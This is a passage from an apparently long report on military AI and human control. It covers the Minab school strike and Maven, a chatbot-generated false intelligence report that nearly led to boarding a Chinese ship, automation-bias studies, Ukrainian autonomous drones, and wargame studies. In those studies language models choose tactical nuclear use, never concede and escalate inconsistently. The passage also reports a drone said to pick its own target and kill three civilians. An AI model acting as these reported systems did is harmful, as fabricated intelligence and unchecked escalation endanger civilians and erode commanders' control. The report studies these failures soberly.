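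These accounts are compatible. People mislabeled the building, the software passed the label on with a recommendation, and other people may have taken the recommendation to mean that somebody had checked. But only the claim that people mislabeled the building has support from many sources.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Preliminary investigation, video, wreckage, the UN mission | Established, though Washington has not formally accepted it |
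| The target record wrongly labeled the building as military | People briefed on the inquiry, speaking to several news organizations | Well supported |
| The military used Maven in that day's strikes | Officials have confirmed Maven's role in the campaign | Established |
| Maven recommended the school site | Bloomberg's sources in the internal review | Reported but not officially confirmed |
| Staff trusted the recommendation too much | The same sources | Plausible; it depends on what people remember thinking |
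| Claude chose the school | The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets | Unsupported |
| Software ordered or carried out the attack | Bloomberg did not report this, and the Pentagon says that commanders decide | Unsupported |

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but the serious dispute is about what that person knew.

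Reports differ on whether the system warned its users. CNN reported that it displayed warnings and senior commanders went ahead anyway. Bloomberg reported that some staff expected Maven to point out stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays the Bloomberg account, but it comes from a partisan newsletter and its headline goes further than that reporting. Both accounts could be true if the warnings and the recommendation came from different programs, or if commanders saw alerts that their staff did not.

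If commanders saw a warning and dismissed it, they controlled the attack but used that control badly, and the remedy is to punish the people responsible or forbid anyone to skip the check. If their staff were waiting for an alert that never came, approval had become a formality, and punishing the person who gave it would do little to prevent another mistake.

The people talking to reporters also have an interest in shifting blame. An officer who approved the list can blame the software, and the company that sells it can blame the data. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

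### Reviewing a thousand targets in a day

Critics often blame the pace of targeting. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate, and that this makes meaningful human control harder.

If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the reviews would take about 167 hours. Finishing them in one day would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

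| Time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | Reviewers working around the clock for one day | What each reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | Read the label and glance at the picture |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 | Check that the label, coordinates and stored image agree, and perhaps run one search |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 | Compare newer images and look in other databases |

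Seven people is a small number compared with the dozens or even hundreds of analysts that the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that handles satellite imagery have at the combatant commands. Reviewers can also start early. Albergotti's sources said that people look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A military that can launch 1,000 strikes in a day can spend an hour reviewing each one. This calculation somewhat overstates the capacity for review, because only a few officers and lawyers have the authority to reject a target, and they have other work that day. But if the review in Iran was hasty, that was mostly a decision about staff and schedules, and using the software did not require that decision.

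More time or more reviewers would not have helped much if the reviewers had only the target record to look at. The record for Minab described a Revolutionary Guards facility and came with a seven-year-old image. In ten minutes, a careful reviewer could have confirmed that the coordinates matched the description and that the missile suited the building, but would not have found the mistake, because all of this information was based on it.

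To catch the error, a reviewer needed something from outside the record, such as a recent satellite image, the 2019 note or the school's website. An internet search takes a minute or two, so ten minutes would have been enough for a reviewer who had instructions to search and a computer that allowed it. Without both, even an hour would not have helped. If the rules had prohibited strikes based on a seven-year-old image, the date of the image might have been enough on its own.

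Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies the current procedure will make that kind of error faster. He added that militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

### The Chinese ship

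In the school case the false information came from people. A few weeks or months later it came from a chatbot.

During the spring, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program circulated across the US military, which quickly made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two others said that military aircraft were already in the air.

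An analyst at a special operations command then found that AI had produced the report. An analyst had used a chatbot, which had wrongly identified the material on board. The military called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying.

The whole account comes from four unnamed people. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so there is no official confirmation or denial. The sources agree on the outline, but "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. Boarding a ship is less aggressive than firing on it, and the Chinese government might have settled for a furious protest, but it would still have been a serious confrontation over something that was not there.

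This could happen without anyone blindly trusting a machine, because the officers who planned the boarding were reading an intelligence report that presented the chatbot's guess as a finding, and they treated it like any other report. Officers will ask for a second opinion if they read that a chatbot thinks a ship may be carrying nuclear components, but if the report states this as fact, they will move on to locating the ship.

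This will become more common as more intelligence starts as AI output. No human was involved in the AI-generated report that the CIA disclosed in April, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Readers who know that a machine wrote a report can allow for that, so such a report is safer in one way than the report on the ship. The danger is greater when an analyst pastes an AI answer into an otherwise ordinary document. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, which makes it harder to tell which tools and rules applied to a given report.

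Any claim that depends on a chatbot should carry a label saying so, along with the material the chatbot was given, and both should stay with the claim when others copy it. The officer planning the boarding would then know what to check first.

### Experiments on automation bias

In both cases, people accepted something they should have questioned. Psychologists have tested this tendency, called automation bias, in experiments where they know the right answer and can change the machine's advice.

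Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which more than 500 people played the operator of an armed drone. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say which it was. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

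The participants were right more often than not before they heard a second opinion, although the task was deliberately hard and a person who is unsure has some reason to listen to one. The result is also relevant to the Pentagon's claim that a human decides, because every participant made the final decision.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on a new targeting tool could make them worse at checking it, and only longer training would help.

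An older experiment comes closest to what reportedly happened with Maven. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges that were always correct. Half also had a computer that alerted them to problems and was usually, but not always, right. Students with the computer noticed only 59 percent of the problems it failed to mention, while those without it noticed 97 percent. Both groups had the same gauges, but the students with the computer had stopped watching them as closely.

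A staff officer who expects the software to flag stale intelligence is in the same position as the students with the computer. The officer's mistake is taking the lack of a warning to mean that all is well, rather than following bad advice.

These studies tested students and members of the public rather than trained targeting officers, in simulations where no one could die. Professionals may take more care, although they also work longer hours and have commanders who want the list finished. None of the studies measured how often American officers wrongly approve a target. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that a person at the end of the process will catch most of the earlier errors.

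### Patriots, Gaza and the first years of Maven

The US military met this problem long before Maven. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March the system classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. In April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. They could have held their fire, but little in their training had prepared them to question the system's classifications.

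In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the website Local Call published accounts of targeting in Gaza from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that it was known to be wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that the program was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, a person approved each attack but checked almost nothing that could have revealed the program's mistakes.

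The United States started using early versions of Maven in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a night raid by American forces in 2019 on the compound of the leader of Islamic State in Syria. During the raid, Maven's image-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that the Americans had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The only survivor of the three men inside said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

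In that case the software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not identify who was inside. A vehicle that appears on the screen during a raid looks like a threat, and the commander had little time to check whether it was one. Shabibi also examined strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived there and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it increased civilian harm.

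Early versions of Maven also identified only about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and fewer than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. Newer models are probably much better, but better recognition alone would not have saved the school, because it was a fixed building on an old list.

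### The reply that people caught one error and AI might have caught the other

Supporters of military AI can answer that human control worked in the ship case, because an analyst found the chatbot's mistake and nobody boarded the ship. They can add that the school case shows the opposite of what critics claim, because people made the mistake and a machine might have prevented it.

The first point is right about that night, but it is a weaker reason for confidence, because a mistake that nobody catches stays in the files as fact instead of becoming a news story about a close call. Four sources know about one false report, but they cannot say how many others are still in circulation or how many reports AI has helped to get right. The analyst also found the error only after aircraft had taken off. A ship takes hours to reach and an operation against it can be called off until the last moment,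 but a cruise missile strike on one of 1,000 targets allows no comparable time to reconsider.

The second point is more persuasive. Software is good at comparing old and new satellite images and at searching the internet for what is at a given address. Albergotti argued that either check could have prevented the disaster, and that AI would be unlikely to make this sort of mistake. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a service such as Google Maps could mark doubtful sites for a person to examine. A program could do this for every entry in the database each night, which no staff of analysts could manage.

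The military seems to agree. After the school strike in Iran, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a Yeshiva World summary of a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

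These are real improvements, but Maven was in use on 28 February and did not prevent the strike. It could have done so with different features, just as an analyst could have with a different database. Maven also still cannot correct the official records. If it flags a school and an officer removes the school from that night's list, the wrong label stays in the records for the next person who draws up a list.

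Flags also work only if people act on them. CNN's sources said that the system had already flagged old intelligence and that commanders went ahead anyway to save time. If the new version marks 300 of 1,000 targets as doubtful on the first day of the next war, commanders will again be tempted to go ahead. If it marks only five, their staff may stop looking at the other 995, as the students with the computer did.

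Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, holds both views. He told Albergotti that the right balance between people and machines will be crucial in future training, and warned against relying too heavily on machine outputs and cutting human review short. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. By his account, targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Better software will help less if nobody is left with the skill to challenge its output.

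### Records that would settle the matter

The Pentagon could settle much of this dispute by checking its records. The most useful record on the school would be the history of its entry in the target database, with the date of each image and the name of everyone who reviewed it. Maven's logs should show whether the site was already on the approved list when the software recommended it, how highly the software ranked it, and what the officers saw on their screens. If warnings appeared, the target-development platform should show who dismissed them and when. These records would show whether CNN's account or Bloomberg's is correct, or how both could be.

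Records of the other targets reviewed that day matter just as much. Approval was a real check if reviewers spent an average of twelve minutes on each target and rejected 80 of them for stated reasons, but probably not if they spent 15 seconds and rejected none. A low rejection rate alone could mean either careless review or an accurate list. Commanders could test the reviewers in an exercise by planting a few known errors in the target lists, such as a hospital labeled as a barracks, and counting how many they miss.

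For the ship, investigators would need the analyst's question to the chatbot, the chatbot's answer and the cargo data behind it. They would also need to know who forwarded the report and whether anyone who handled it knew that AI had been used.

Some of this work has been done, but it is not public. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the officer leading the investigation into the school strike submitted an initial report to Central Command in April, and that the command restricted access to what witnesses had told him. As of early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, but another source said that both could have been done at the same time. In October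 Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of how Maven ranks targets would help an enemy hide them. But two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong, which would not need to include those details. In March, Orenstein (2026) argued in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of war requires militaries to learn from the strike, and officers elsewhere cannot learn from interviews they are not allowed to read. The article in Foreign Policy In Focus proposed a standing rule that grave civilian harm should lead to a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting. Any commander would find it hard to accept a pause during a war, but the audit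 and the accounting would not slow strikes.

Congress could also require the logs. The records clause in the Senate committee's draft defense act covers autonomous weapons, so it would probably miss decision-support software such as Maven, where a person approves the target but the reasons for the approval are in doubt. If the logs exist, a report on the school could be conclusive on most of these points. President Trump, asked in July whether he would release the findings, said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

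## Does the speed of war require machines to decide?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that armies will soon have too little time to review every target carefully. They say that attacks are getting faster and larger, that jamming cuts the radio link a person would use to approve or stop a strike, and that rival armies will let machines choose targets whatever anyone else does. They conclude that an army that waits for its people to decide will lose.

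Speed and jamming call for different amounts of autonomy. A weapon may have to fire by itself when there are only seconds to respond, but jamming may require only a drone that can finish an attack somebody has already ordered. The argument for letting machines decide is strong for a ship under missile attack and much weaker for a planned strike on a building.

### How many seconds a defender has

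A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers 25 kilometers in about 83 seconds. Suppose a ship's radar first detects the missile at that distance, and the captain wants to hit it at least five kilometers away with an interceptor that flies at 900 meters a second. The missile reaches the five-kilometer point after about 67 seconds, and the interceptor must launch almost six seconds before that to meet it there. The crew therefore has about 61 seconds to confirm what the object is, decide and fire, and less if the captain wants time for a second shot.

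In a minute, a trained person can make one decision about whether to fire, but may not have time to check it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had about a minute and made the wrong decision.

The time available depends on the sensors as much as on the missile:

| Missile's speed | Detected at 10 km | Detected at 25 km | Detected at 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 meters a second | 33 seconds | 83 seconds | 333 seconds |
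| 1,000 meters a second | 10 seconds | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2,000 meters a second | 5 seconds | 13 seconds | 50 seconds |

A navy that keeps a radar aircraft above its ships can therefore win back some of the time that faster missiles take away.

Large numbers of drones are harder to handle. If 40 drones arrive within 100 seconds, the crew has an average of 2.5 seconds for each. An operator who needs ten seconds per drone could judge ten of them. Four operators could barely cover all 40 if the drones came evenly spaced from four directions. An attacker would try to avoid that pattern.

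No crew can approve every shot in such an attack, but an officer can make one decision that covers them all. The officer can judge that everything approaching low and fast from the sea is hostile, switch on the automatic mode, and switch it off if an airliner strays into the area. The need to fire faster than a crew can approve each shot therefore justifies dropping those approvals, but not removing the officer.

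An officer planning to strike a building has hours or days to decide, because the building will not move. Any hurry comes from the commander's own timetable. Hitting 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, as in Iran, gives the enemy less time to hide, but a commander can leave the doubtful targets until the second day.

Some attacks fall between these cases. A truck that launches rockets and drives away within ten minutes leaves no time for a long review. Software can help a great deal by finding the truck and working out which weapon could reach it, and a person can still look at a live image and decide whether to strike. Ten minutes limits how thoroughly that person can check the target but leaves ample time to refuse the strike.

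### How drones finish an attack under jamming

Jamming is a more serious obstacle to human control than speed, because an operator with plenty of time still can't control a weapon without a link to it. Pilots fly Ukraine's first-person-view drones by watching live video. According to an estimate in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, jamming brought down at least half of these drones in early 2025 before they reached a target.

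Ukraine has responded mainly with software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight without needing a radio signal. Once the pilot has marked a target, a small computer on the drone looks for the same object in each new video frame, measures how far it has drifted from the center of the picture, and turns the drone to bring it back.

One such module, the TFL-1, guides a drone over the final 400 to 500 meters, according to RBC-Ukraine. Other systems start from farther away. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) puts the average distance for recognizing targets in combat at one kilometer, up from 300 meters, with two kilometers possible in good conditions. A longer distance leaves more time for the scene to change after the pilot chooses a target. At 25 meters a second, a drone covers 500 meters in 20 seconds,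 and little will change in that time, but two kilometers takes 80 seconds, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

The reported gains are large, though the figures do not agree:

- CSIS gives a success rate of 10 to 20 percent for drones under constant manual control and 70 to 80 percent for those that navigate by themselves. Units that once sent eight or nine drones at a target could often send one or two.
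- An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters a higher figure for piloted drones, 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Against that baseline, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be an improvement of roughly one and a half to two and a half times.
- All of the TFL-1's first ten test launches hit. A drone that really hits three times out of four would do that about once in 18 such tests.
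- The commander of a National Guard drone unit reported mixed results, in contrast to developers who claimed 80 percent, according to Euromaidan Press.

None of these figures comes from a trial comparing the same pilots on the same kinds of target with and without the software. CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, including some that sell these systems. Its success rate also counts strikes within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The improvement is probably still real, because soldiers who depend on the drones have kept asking for them. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot said his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometers away without the extra guidance. Trench Art reports that the technology reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing ones in 2026.

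Because a person still chooses the target, these drones would seem to satisfy even Senator Schiff's proposed rule for weapons that lose contact. Jamming is a good reason to let a machine finish an attack, but it is a reason to let the machine pick the target only if the link fails before the pilot has found one. Even then, one alternative is to control the drone through a thin optical fiber, which jammers cannot affect. Both armies fly some drones this way, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

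### Who chooses the targets in Ukraine

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, has said that drones account for about 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones flown entirely by hand, so it does not measure how many targets machines select.

In early 2025, people still selected nearly all targets in the war in Ukraine. CSIS found that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain" and that the technology was not ready for more autonomy. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Even the first attack without infantry, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, used robots that soldiers steered remotely.

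Since then, software has taken over more of the search. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report (Мартищенко), quotes a description of the change from the operator's side, in which the pilot may not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometer away and marks it with a square. A pilot who accepts that square has approved the target but may know very little about it. Staff at headquarters who approve targets from a ranked list face the same problem, but the pilot has less time to look.

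Other drones have reportedly needed no pilot's approval to attack. Dubow (2026), in the opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, says that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no connection to its operator chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and object-recognition software in the wreckage. The software was unencrypted, so they could examine what the drone had been looking for.

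This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most claims about autonomous weapons, but it comes from one side in the war. Recognition software in a wreck proves that the drone could find targets, but investigators would also have to rule out that an operator marked a target before losing contact to prove that the drone chose this one itself.

Ukraine may have done the same thing earlier. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, summarizes a New Scientist interview in which the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described an experiment near Bakhmut about two years before. He said the drones flew into a set area, lost contact as planned, searched for targets and attacked them. His evidence was the destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers later found there, but on a busy front other weapons could have been responsible. According to the article,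 such drones are not in wide use.

In late 2026, machines appear to choose the target in some attacks, and people choose or at least confirm it in most. Neither army publishes a count, and the share of attacks in which machines choose could be rising quickly.

### Whether competition forces armies to automate

In the March threat assessment, ODNI wrote that remotely operated and autonomous weapons had shortened the time for tactical adaptation in Ukraine, with both sides devising new measures and countermeasures "in the span of weeks". This is good evidence that an army that adapts slowly falls behind. A drone that takes three years to buy will face jammers its designers didn't know about.

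But the weeks in that finding measure how long engineers and soldiers need to change their equipment. The finding doesn't show that any single attack happens too fast for a person. Such rapid change does make control harder, because recognition software needs a constant supply of new images as the enemy changes its camouflage, and every update can introduce new mistakes. If a version is useful for only six weeks, a two-week test takes up a third of that time, and commanders will be tempted to skip it. An army in this position needs a faster way of testing more than it needs a machine that chooses targets.

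Rivals will certainly have the technology. A 2026 LB.ua article about AI guidance and the decoys meant to fool it is headlined *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped"). The computer found in Zaporizhzhia is an ordinary commercial product, so an export ban is unlikely to keep it from a determined army for long.

An army whose people choose the targets will not necessarily lose. That depends on how much an army gains by letting machines choose instead. The hit rates from Ukraine are for drones that steer themselves, mostly toward targets a person picked, so they do not measure that gain. An army could get most of the benefit of self-steering drones while its people still choose the targets.

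Having too few soldiers is a better reason to let machines decide more than having too little time. According to CSIS, Ukraine wants autonomous systems mainly because Russia has more troops. One operator cannot pick targets for twenty drones at once, and if Russia solved this problem first, Ukraine might have to accept more mistakes or lose ground. A Ukrainian commander could reasonably decide to send drones that pick their own targets over a stretch of front that civilians have left, but would need a much better reason to send them over Zaporizhzhia, where civilians still live.

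If both armies let machines decide, neither may gain an advantage, and both will have weapons that sometimes attack the wrong target. An agreement could in principle prevent this, if each army could trust the other to keep it.

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

The argument from speed also applies to decisions above the level of a single drone. Armies are starting to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to compare options, and getting answers in seconds is attractive in a crisis. Several researchers have tested what these models recommend.

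In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the type meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated a less extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options for making a concession. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

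GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A deadline meant that a losing side had a last turn, after which its defeat was final. The model had the same opportunity to reason on each turn in both kinds of game, so the difference is not quite evidence about haste. The deadlines also came with different stories, and Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. The rules also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory.

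In a larger and simpler test, researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in less than 2 percent. The models were also inconsistent when asked the same question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts, and for 24 percent the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The test had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether experts would threaten nuclear force more or less often.

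Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision about whether a nuclear-armed country should destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. Each model faced three versions of the situation in four languages, 30 times each. Five of the models launched in most runs under every condition. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English but only 17 percent in Japanese. The high rates are not surprising, because launching always won the game and the instructions called it an academic exercise and never mentioned civilians. The effect of language is harder to explain, and an officer would hardly expect a translation to change the advice.

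GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results:

| Study and conditions | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Tactical use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country toward a known last turn | Tactical use in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
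| Touchent | Make one decision against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Some studies make this model look cautious, and others make it look reckless. The rates mostly reflect each test's rules and wording, and newer models may behave differently. That sensitivity is a good reason not to let such a model make decisions about escalation, because in a real crisis nobody would have carefully chosen the wording.

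A more abstract experiment suggests that communication might help prevent war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games with four models, in which each player could attack or do nothing. When two players did not know when the game would end, 65 percent of games ended in war, nearly always on the first move. That share rose to 100 percent when the players knew which round was last, and to 81 percent when a third player was added. It fell to 42.5 percent when two players could exchange non-binding messages. Chupilkin does not claim that governments would behave the same way.

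Users can also directly reduce a model's tendency to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of a 2024 wargame in which all five models escalated. They used one small model to play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature.

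*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same 2024 wargame, arguing that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make a catastrophic decision. Elbaum and Panter's fix takes little effort and is worth using in any planning tool. But they ran each version only ten times, too few to rule out a disaster that happens once in a thousand crises.

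### Fast defense and slow escalation

Speed also increases the risk of starting a war by mistake, which the four-step argument leaves out. Suppose two hostile warships are both set to return fire automatically within two seconds. A faulty sensor on one could lead to thirty shots in a minute, before either captain had contacted headquarters. Apart from the sensor, both ships would have worked as designed, and both governments would then have to deal with the deaths of sailors.

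In 86 percent of the games in Payne's simulation, an accident made a player's move more aggressive than intended, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Real leaders can ask whether a move was intended, if they have time. Elbaum and Panter point out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow down until tempers cool. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers talked for 43 recorded hours, which would have been of little use if an automated system had already responded.

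A government can keep fast reactions and still give people time to decide. Its ships could fire automatically at missiles and drones that are about to hit them, while a person would have to approve any attack on the place they were launched from. The Pentagon's directive already tends toward this approach, since its exemption for supervised weapons covers local defense but not attacks elsewhere. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and Melanie Sisson's proposed rule for cyberattacks similarly reserve other dangerous decisions for people.

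A fast defense may give commanders more time to decide whether to strike back. A captain whose guns have stopped an attack by 40 drones can wait for orders, but one who expects to lose the ship has a strong reason to strike back at once.

The line between defense and attack is not always clear. A truck that has just launched rockets may be about to launch more, so destroying it is partly defense. An approaching aircraft may have a crew, and shooting it down could start the war that the rule was meant to prevent. Governments could treat both cases as attacks that need a person's approval, accepting that some launchers will escape. This would hurt them militarily, but less than an accidental war between nuclear powers. A working channel between Washington and Beijing for handling incidents would also help.

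### Forecasts for 2030

Retired general David Petraeus, a former CIA director, predicts much more autonomy by 2030, including autonomous systems, AI "staff officers" and "the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems", according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). In such a network, sensors would send what they find to a central program, which would direct the weapons with little or no human involvement. He also expects autonomous systems to become more common in Ukraine by the end of 2026.

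Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expected machines to replace people fully or partly by 2027 and the battlefield to become "totally ruthless", according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. At the time, Ukraine's AI drones could not hit a moving truck. A soldier who tested the TFL-1 has since said that it could track a moving target from 400 meters.

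The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls the war in Ukraine one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. He founded a company that makes AI-enabled drones for the war, so he stands to gain if he is right.

Petraeus's forecast is plausible, partly because little has to happen for it to come true. One experimental unit could count as "the beginning" of a network, and the Pentagon plans to have a whole command for autonomous warfare working by October 2027. Steering and recognition have gone from trials to wide use in about two years, which is a reason to think he may be right about the technology. His forecast is a much weaker guide to how many decisions commanders will hand over to machines, since that depends on what the drones hit by mistake and on what governments allow.

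Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans will always decide what to shoot, and when, seems to contradict this forecast. Both could be true in 2030 if the Pentagon counts an officer's decision to switch on a network as the decision to shoot each of the thousand targets the network picks that day.

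## What human control means in cyber operations and weapons design

An officer who switches on a network of weapons makes one decision that covers many attacks. People who run cyber operations or design weapons already have to make such broad decisions, because they cannot approve every action or attack separately. ODNI lists both fields among the uses of AI that need careful engineering.

Suppose the commander in the valley decides to disable the enemy radar through its computer network instead of with a munition. The operation may consist of thousands of small steps, most of them routine, such as checking whether a machine responds. A program that took three steps a second would take 10,800 in an hour, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 30 hours to check them all. The reviewer would also learn little from any single step, because the harm usually comes from where the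 steps lead, for instance out of the radar's network and into the airport's.

Weapons designers have plenty of time to make decisions, but they have no specific attack to assess. For example, an engineer decides in 2026 how closely a signal must match the target profile before the munition dives. An officer launches the munition in 2031, a year after the airport installed a new radar that the engineer did not know about. The engineer's choice affected that attack, but the engineer could not have approved or refused it.

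People can still exercise control in both fields, but over broader decisions than a single attack. In a cyber operation, they can decide which networks a program may access, how long it may run and what it may damage. In weapons design, they can decide which tests a weapon must pass before it goes into production.

### Who authorizes American cyber operations

US Cyber Command carries out most of the military's offensive cyber operations, under authority from the president. A 2012 directive from President Obama required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which lets a president delegate defined authorities to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. The memorandum is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much authority presidents have delegated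 or how the rules have changed since.

The CIA needs a presidential finding, a written decision that the operation is necessary, before it carries out a covert cyber operation. The military generally does not need one, because Congress has defined its clandestine cyber operations as traditional military activity. The secretary of defense must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation.

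These rules determine who may order an operation, but the public ones do not say how many of its steps a program may take by itself. Directive 3000.09 does not set that limit either, because the 2023 text excludes cyber tools. A munition that selects a radar as its target on its own normally needs senior review under the directive, while a program that finds and disables the same radar through a network does not. The law of war still applies to the program.

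The exclusion makes some sense, because malicious software has always acted without supervision once released, and much of the directive was written with physical weapons in mind. But an AI agent that chooses its own route through a network makes far more decisions than an older program that repeats one technique. The Pentagon may have an equivalent standard of human judgment for such agents, but it has not published one.

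### The extortion case that Gabbard cited

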